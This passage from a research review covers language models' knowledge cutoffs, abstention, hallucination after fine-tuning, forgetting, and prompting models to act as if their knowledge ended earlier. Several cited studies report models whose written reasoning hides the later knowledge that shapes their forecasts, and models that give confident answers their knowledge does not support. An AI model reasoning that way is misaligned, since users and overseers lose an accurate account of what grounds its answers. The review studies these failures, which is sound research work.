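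An older experiment helps explain why learning can damage abstention. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on factual questions and answers. Before training, they asked the model each question 170 times, using different worked examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then built equal-sized training sets with different shares of unknown facts.

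The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did little harm. By 50 passes, the model had learned everything in the training set and had become worse at other questions. Across all the runs, a simple formula described its accuracy on the test questions well:

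$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the size of the training set and the other two numbers count the known and unknown examples that the model had learned so far. Learning an unknown fact therefore cost slightly more than learning a known one gained.

The model also got worse at recalling facts it had known very well, those for which its most likely answer had always been right in the initial test. After 50 passes through a training set of only unknown facts, it answered just 55.8% of the questions about them correctly, compared with 95.6% with early stopping. After equally long training on facts it already partly knew, it answered 97.5% correctly, so long training alone doesn't explain the loss.

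Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model learns a habit of giving answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support. The model also gave more wrong answers about kinds of fact that were not in the training set, which fits this explanation. But they measured how often the model made up answers by counting wrong ones, and those would also increase if the new facts had overwritten old ones.

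Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" seemed to prevent the loss of accuracy from longer training. When half the training questions were unknown, the model trained on the real answers fell from 43.0% accuracy on all test questions at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 passes. The model trained to say "I don't know" stayed at 61.8% accuracy on the questions it answered. But by the end it answered only 55.6% of the test questions, so it got about 34% of all of them right, compared with 38.8% for the model trained on the real answers.

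These results come from a single model, but later work supports the main finding. Shen and colleagues extended it from wrong answers to the loss of abstention, in Llama and Qwen models. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) separates the kinds of knowledge that most earlier experiments mixed in training, to see where the hallucinations arise. It also cites evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, which could explain why a model gives them in response to the wrong questions.

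### Updating a model with a year of web pages

Much larger updates have given more encouraging results. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) trained six open base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on web pages collected after each model's cutoff. Most runs used 6 billion tokens of pages that a filter had rated highly for educational value. For five of the models, the pages came from web crawls between March 2024 and June 2025.

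The test questions were true-or-false and multiple-choice, drawn from daily news. The main score, macro-F1, averages performance over the possible answers, so a model that answers "yes" to everything scores badly. On questions about events after the original cutoff, the score rose in five of the six models, with an average gain of 0.043 across all six. On questions about earlier events, it rose by 0.027 on average.

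This result is more encouraging than those from fine-tuning, and the training data probably explains much of the difference. Only 30–40% of the web addresses in each new crawl were absent from earlier crawls. The old pages that made some models' effective cutoffs so early help here, because training on them again reinforces what the model had already learned. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, trained for ten passes over a small set of articles. The two results are compatible, because Öncel and colleagues never gave their models the option to abstain. A model could improve on both old and new facts while losing its ability to say "I don't know".

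Many individual answers also change in ways the averages don't show. On true-or-false questions about later events, 25.3% of OLMo2-7B's answers went from wrong to right and 13.1% went from right to wrong. Over 191 comparisons covering different models and settings, the share of answers that became wrong was roughly 0.60 times the share that became right, plus 2.5 percentage points.

Öncel and colleagues call the newly wrong answers forgetting, but many must be guesses that changed. If a model flipped a coin for every true-or-false question before and after training, it would "gain" 25% of the answers and "forget" another 25%. The published rates also disagree with the paper's accuracy table. For OLMo2-7B on earlier events, the rates imply that accuracy rose by 16.7 points, while the table shows a rise from 62% to 69%.

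### Questions about events the model never read about

To rule out recall, Öncel and colleagues wrote another set of questions from pages published after the last training data. Continued pretraining still helped five of the six models. The changes ranged from −0.007 for Llama 3.1 8B to +0.059 for OLMo2-7B and averaged +0.028 across all six. The smallest gain among the five was 0.017, and retraining two of the models shifted their results on the main test by up to 0.015, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the individual figures.

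Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with knowledge. On the main test's true-or-false questions about later events, Gemma 3 1B's macro-F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.60, while its accuracy rose only from 56% to 60%. The model learned, in part, to balance its "yes" and "no" answers better.

A further experiment gives stronger evidence that training on newer text helps a model anticipate later events. The researchers updated Llama 3.2 3B in three steps, each with six months of pages. After the first step, which used pages from the first half of 2024, the model's score rose by 0.024 on questions about that period and by 0.059 on questions about the first half of 2025. Its total gain on the 2025 questions after all three steps was 0.082, so most of it came before the model had seen any text from 2025. Its score on questions about events from 2020 to 2023 rose by only 0.016, but should have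 risen about as much if the model had just become better at answering this kind of question.

This makes it harder to say what an honest answer is. Suppose a model's data ends in June and someone asks whether a central bank cut interest rates in September. The model may have learned that officials were preparing a cut. It could reply that its information ends in June, when a cut looked likely. That would be better than "yes", which presents an inference as a fact, or "I don't know", which leaves out something useful.

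How much a forecast adds depends on how good it is. If the true probability of a cut is $p$ and the model reports $q$, its expected squared error is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 .$$

With $p=0.6$, a flat "yes" ($q=1$) gives an error of 0.40, an even-odds "I don't know" ($q=0.5$) gives 0.25, and an honest forecast ($q=p$) gives 0.24. For a weak hunch like this, abstaining is almost as good as the honest forecast. With $p=0.9$, the errors are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.09, so abstaining is by far the worst of the three.

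Abstention training usually ignores the option of giving a hedged forecast. TruthRL's standard reward, for example, gives no credit for saying "probably". To make an honest forecast, a model would also need to distinguish what it inferred from what it read. Öncel and colleagues didn't test whether models can do this, because theirs could only pick an answer. Even an outside observer can find it hard to tell which a model did, as with GPT-4o's correct date for the Biden–Xi meeting.

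### A forgotten fact that the model still claims to know

Further training can also remove facts, so the test can run in reverse. Suppose R-Tuning has taught a model to follow a correct answer with "I am sure", and later training on other subjects makes it lose that answer. If its certainty tracks its knowledge, it should now say "I am unsure". If it had memorised "I am sure" for that question, it would give a wrong answer and still say it was sure. The comparison group would be facts the model has kept from the same "certain" set.

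Nobody seems to have run a well-controlled version of this experiment either. Experiments that deliberately remove knowledge from a model come close. The Zephyr model kept making up answers after unlearning, but it had rarely abstained before.

Two experiments suggest that measures of a model's uncertainty can go out of date while its abilities stay much the same. *Continual Calibration* (2026) trained Pythia-1.4B on a series of language tasks and tracked sets of possible answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. After the first round of training, the sets contained the right answer only 67% of the time, although average accuracy stayed within five points of its starting level. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) trained a model on using tools and then on science questions. One training method preserved the model's abilities but left an average gap of 51 percentage points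 between its confidence and its accuracy. A method designed to preserve calibration reduced the gap to about 13 points at similar accuracy. Neither experiment followed individual facts as a model lost them.

The reverse test has another difficulty, because a model that stops giving an answer may still have the knowledge behind it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this with an artificial language in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. Its grammar expands each symbol into a pair of simpler symbols, level by level, until it produces a sequence of tokens. Each symbol has several equivalent expansions, so the language has synonyms. The researchers trained small models on the full grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half the expansions.

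The models soon stopped producing the missing expansions. But internally they still treated those expansions as equivalent to the ones in use, and they could still interpret them in a prompt. This ability deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

Luo and colleagues trace the difference to two kinds of change in the weights. The fine-tuning data consistently pushes the model away from the missing expansions, so with learning rate $\eta$ the weights move a distance proportional to $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. Random variation between batches pushes the weights in changing directions, so this distance grows only as $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Halving the learning rate should therefore double the time it takes to suppress the behaviour and quadruple the time it takes to damage the internal representations. Their runs at three learning rates fit both predictions.

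A small model trained on English and French behaved similarly. After further training on English alone, it stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representations of French sentences began to deteriorate only after step 100. If the researchers reintroduced French before step 100, the model recovered it immediately. Two Qwen coding models showed a similar separation only in limited cases.

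If abstention works the same way, learning new facts could quickly suppress "I don't know" while leaving the internal signal for missing knowledge intact. Shen and colleagues' results seem to count against this, because known and unknown questions became hard to tell apart in the activations of their fine-tuned Llama. But they plotted activations from the last layer, which depend heavily on what the model is about to say. Probing the middle layers, where Ferrando and colleagues found the directions for unknown names, would be a better test.

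It is also unclear how far the result applies to factual knowledge. Luo and colleagues tested grammar, languages and code formatting, which all come up constantly in pretraining. Pretraining reinforces a fact much less if it appeared in only a handful of documents, so the fact might be lost from the weights almost as soon as the model stops giving it in answers.

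## Whether a model can act as if its knowledge ended earlier

Further training can make a model stop using knowledge that it still has. Some researchers want to get the same result with an instruction. For instance, someone who backtests a model on events from 2024 might tell it to answer as if its training data ended in December 2022. To comply, the model has to identify which of its knowledge is from after that date and answer without it. An instruction about dates can have only a superficial effect. One system prompt changed the year a model stated but not its verb tenses, so researchers need to check whether the instruction also changes the model's answers to other questions.

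### Direct and indirect questions

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces three sets of questions. The factual questions have answers that changed over time. A model acting as if its knowledge ended in 2022 should name Joe Biden as the US president, not Donald Trump. The semantic questions are about what a word means. With a cutoff around 2010, the model should take "TikTok" to mean the sound of a clock. The counterfactual questions are about something that a later event disrupted. With a cutoff in 2018, the model should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

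DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o averaged 82.5% success on factual questions, 70.0% on semantic ones and 19.2% on counterfactual ones. The semantic figure is weaker than it looks, because a definition counted as a success if it moved even slightly towards the old meaning. Random changes in wording would therefore succeed about half the time.

To answer the counterfactual questions, a model has to discard 2021 and then work out what people expected in 2018. The instruction told models to think silently and reply with only the answer, which left an ordinary model no room to work this out. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, succeeded on 70–72% of these questions, compared with 13–15% for DeepSeek-V3. Much of the failure may therefore come from difficulty reconstructing the old expectation rather than dating the new fact.

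### Forecasts before and after the real cutoff

Later events can also influence a model's answers without being mentioned in them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this influence in forecasts in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They gave nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Some questions had resolved before the earliest of the models' real cutoffs, so every model could have seen the outcomes. The others resolved after the latest cutoff, so no model could have seen how they turned out. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups of questions.

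Accuracy here is measured by the Brier score, $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the probability a model gives to "yes" and $y$ is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if no. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Despite the instruction to act as if its knowledge ended earlier, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a country would join NATO in 2023, citing the Turkish and Hungarian ratifications. One did, so it scored 0. It gave a 67% chance that a country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025. None did, so it scored $0.67^2\approx 0.45$.

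The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two sets of questions. It closed 91% of the gap in business, leaving a difference of 0.010, but only 33% in politics and geopolitics, leaving 0.111. The original gaps must have been about 0.11 and 0.17, so the models had considerable knowledge to suppress in both areas. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

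The models' written reasoning rarely revealed the problem. An automated check found no reference to later information in at least 98% of it. A weak influence is enough to improve a forecast, as Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show with a simple model. Suppose a model's honest forecast is $p_h$, and memory pulls it a fraction $w$ of the way towards the outcome:

$$p=(1-w)\,p_h+w\,y,\qquad (p-y)^2=(1-w)^2(p_h-y)^2 .$$

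With $w=0.3$, the squared error falls by 51%, although the forecast has moved less than a third of the way.

Checking what a model reads may not reveal the influence of later knowledge either. In *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents*, Ye (2026) had models compare pairs of companies using only old financial filings. Knowing more about one company's future revenue did not make a model investigate that company more. When Ye put a future revenue figure in the prompt, the model's search hardly changed, but its final choice shifted towards the company whose figure it had seen.

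### Whether the later questions were harder

Part of the gap could exist because the later questions were harder. Metaculus forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, counting only predictions from each question's first two weeks. This 0.011 difference is much smaller than the gaps that remained after the instruction, which averaged 0.064 to 0.097 depending on the type of model and prompt. Li and colleagues compare the 0.011 with a gap of 0.13, but that appears to be the gap without the instruction.

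The human comparison doesn't account for how far ahead the model has to forecast. The human forecasters could read current news, but a model that followed the instruction perfectly would forecast everything from January 2023. The earlier questions resolved within about 15 months of that date, and the later ones about two years or more after it. Events further ahead are usually harder to predict, so even a model that complied perfectly might do worse on the later questions.

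Questions that resolved in late 2024 provide a better check, because they fall before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better on them, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither could have seen. Both models answered the same questions, so difficulty alone can't explain the difference. But the comparison relies on declared cutoffs, which are often unreliable.

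DeepSeek may also have known more about the background without having seen the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie tested five models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs. Four of them still did better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061, presumably because their knowledge of the background was fresher. This distinction matters more for finding out whether a model memorised the results than for judging whether the models followed the instruction, since background from 2024 was also off limits.

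### Recalling the cutoff and the dates first

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve compliance by changing what a model writes before its answer. They kept Gao and colleagues' instruction and added two short steps:

1. The model states its assumed cutoff in one sentence.
2. It gives a one-sentence overview of events relevant to the question, with their years.
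3. It answers.

One question asks when YouTube launched its Partner Program, with a knowledge cutoff of 2005. The model chose 2007, the real date, when given the original instruction. With the added steps, it first wrote that the programme had not launched before 2005 and then chose "Never launched", the answer scored as correct.

The table gives success rates with the original instruction and then with both added steps.

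| Model | Factual | Semantic | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1%, 80.3% | 68.5%, 68.8% | 39.0%, 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7%, 74.3% | 66.8%, 71.1% | 50.5%, 66.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.7%, 78.8% | 66.6%, 68.3% | 61.6%, 70.2% |

The largest gains are on counterfactual questions. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning instead cut GPT-4o's success rate on these questions from 50.5% to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning brings up later facts, which the model then uses. That seems to conflict with DeepSeek-R1's good results, but a model trained to reason may handle such facts differently from one prompted to reason.

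These rates depend heavily on the setup. In a second measure, Asai and colleagues counted any change from the usual answer as a success, as Gao and colleagues had. By that measure, GPT-4o succeeded on 56.7% of counterfactual questions with the original instruction, compared with 14.4% in Gao and colleagues' paper. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every tested model could answer without a cutoff, and offered four options where Gao and colleagues describe two. Either change might contribute to the higher rate, but the low average of 19.2% is not a fixed property of these models.

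To rule out missing knowledge, they also built the Multi-cutoff Historical Event Benchmark (MHEB), which contains 900 events from the 13th to the 21st century. Llama 3.3 70B could date every event to the right year. They then gave the model a cutoff between zero and nine years before each event and asked whether the event had ever occurred. The model correctly answered "No" 72.0% of the time with the original instruction and 89.5% with both added steps.

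The improvement may overstate how well the model sorts events by date. The right answer in all of these tests was "No", so a stronger tendency to say "No" would also raise the score, just as general caution would on EHQ-3000. To measure how well the model sorts events, the benchmark would also need events from before the cutoff, where the right answer is "Yes".

### Where later knowledge leaks through

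*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at the language-technology conference EACL, tested three models from 2024 on several tasks. In one, a model was asked for the exact date of an unpredictable event, such as a disaster, while assuming the event was still in the future. The only acceptable response was to decline. Liu and colleagues first checked that the model could recall the date without a cutoff, so it couldn't be declining just because it didn't know the date.

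The table shows how often models gave the real date, grouped by the length of time from the assumed cutoff to the event. The last column is for a different procedure, in which the model answered, then had to check whether it had used later information and try again if it had.

| Model | One week | 30 days | One year | One week, with self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.0% | 9.5% | 3.5% | 34.1% |
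| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | 5.3% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.7% | 94.4% | 71.7% | 20.0% |

GPT-4o and Claude mostly followed the instruction when the event was a year from the cutoff, but did much worse when it was a week away. They may have compared dates only roughly, so that a cutoff and an event in the same month seemed to match. Gemini gave the date almost regardless of the instruction. It improved greatly after the self-check, which suggests that it could recognise the violation but did not check for one while answering. It may also have improved because the follow-up question hinted that the first reply was unwelcome.

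In another task, models had to list notable computer science papers published before a cutoff within a given year. The leakage rate was at least 38% for every model and prompt, and 86% for GPT-4o with an explicit instruction. This rate appears to be the share of lists that contain at least one paper from after the cutoff. If each list had five or six papers, and each paper had the same independent chance of being too late, a rate of 86% would mean that about 30% of the papers were too late. Liu and colleagues suggest that a paper's publication date is a minor detail in the training text compared with its content.

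Holding back later knowledge can also make a model worse at using its earlier knowledge. When GPT-4o was asked to predict share prices a year ahead, its predictions were within 3% of the real price 87% of the time. With an explicit instruction to avoid later information, that fell to 7%. But the average gap between its predictions and human analysts' forecasts rose from about $72 to $491, so it was not making the forecast a well-informed person would have made at the time.

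### Stronger control over dated knowledge

Changing a model's activations can help it comply with an instruction to assume an earlier date. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active when a model reasoned from the assumed date. In one example, they told Qwen3.5-27B that it was January 2021 and asked which companies Microsoft might buy. Seven of eight answers named Activision Blizzard, which Microsoft announced it would buy a year later. After the researchers amplified one of these features, three of eight answers named it.

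In one of the changed responses, the model's reasoning dated the announcement to April 2022 and concluded that it was not known in January 2021. The month was wrong, but the model correctly placed the event after the cutoff and left Activision out. This is a good example of sorting by date, though a forecaster in 2021 might reasonably have named Activision anyway. Suppressing features that seemed to represent the use of later knowledge had no useful effect.

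Training can also help. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) trained two Qwen models with a different cutoff for each question. The model lists dated evidence before predicting, and a checker counts the claims that come from after the cutoff. If any response in a group contains such a claim, each response gets a reward of $e^{-0.5n}$, where $n is the number of such claims it contains. Accuracy affects the reward only when no response in the group contains any. The share of claims from after the cutoff fell from 2.1–12.7% with an instruction alone to 0.6–3.7% with training.

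The trained models may still have used outcomes without citing them. One task was to rank companies by their share returns over six months from around the start of the pandemic. The trained models scored 0.625 and 0.630, where random rankings average 0.5. The untrained models scored 0.476 and 0.497 on events after their real cutoffs. Zhang and Stadie attribute the higher scores to genuine prediction, but share returns are hard to predict, and hidden recall of the outcomes would also raise the scores. Testing the trained models on the later events would help distinguish the two explanations.

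### A pretended gap and a real one

When a model told to assume an earlier cutoff still uses later facts, this suggests that it has weak control over which knowledge it uses by date, but it is poor evidence that the model can't recognise a real gap, where it has no answer to suppress. In the *TEMPO* experiments, the untrained models used information from after the assumed cutoff in 2–13% of their claims about past events, compared with at most 0.7% for events after their real cutoffs.

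A good internal signal for missing knowledge could make it harder for a model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier. If Lindsey and colleagues' account of Claude applies to other models, a familiar name and a known answer switch off the default refusal. When a model is asked in 2026 about the 2024 election, the signal would correctly indicate that it has the answer. To act as if it didn't, the model would have to override that signal using the date of the event. Success would not show that the model can detect missing knowledge, since it could comply by comparing the event's date with the pretended cutoff.

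Language models can recognise a limit on a character's knowledge and still fail to respect it when playing that character. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tested models that had to speak as characters who could not hear a conversation or did not know its language. Most of the 11 open models correctly identified what a character could perceive, but the open models still used what was said in the conversation in most of their replies. Most of the six proprietary models respected the limit.

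Many of the cutoff tests also reward a model for denying that later events happened, instead of saying it doesn't know. A model whose data really ended in 2004 would have no grounds for saying that YouTube's Partner Program never launched. ChatGPT made the same mistake when it confidently denied that Maduro had been captured.

Models that never saw the later text could provide a better standard. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models, each trained from scratch on text up to a particular year. A researcher could put the same questions to the 2020 model and to a later one told to answer as if its knowledge ended in 2020. If the later model denied events that the 2020 model couldn't confirm, it would be following the instruction but not answering as a model without the later knowledge would.
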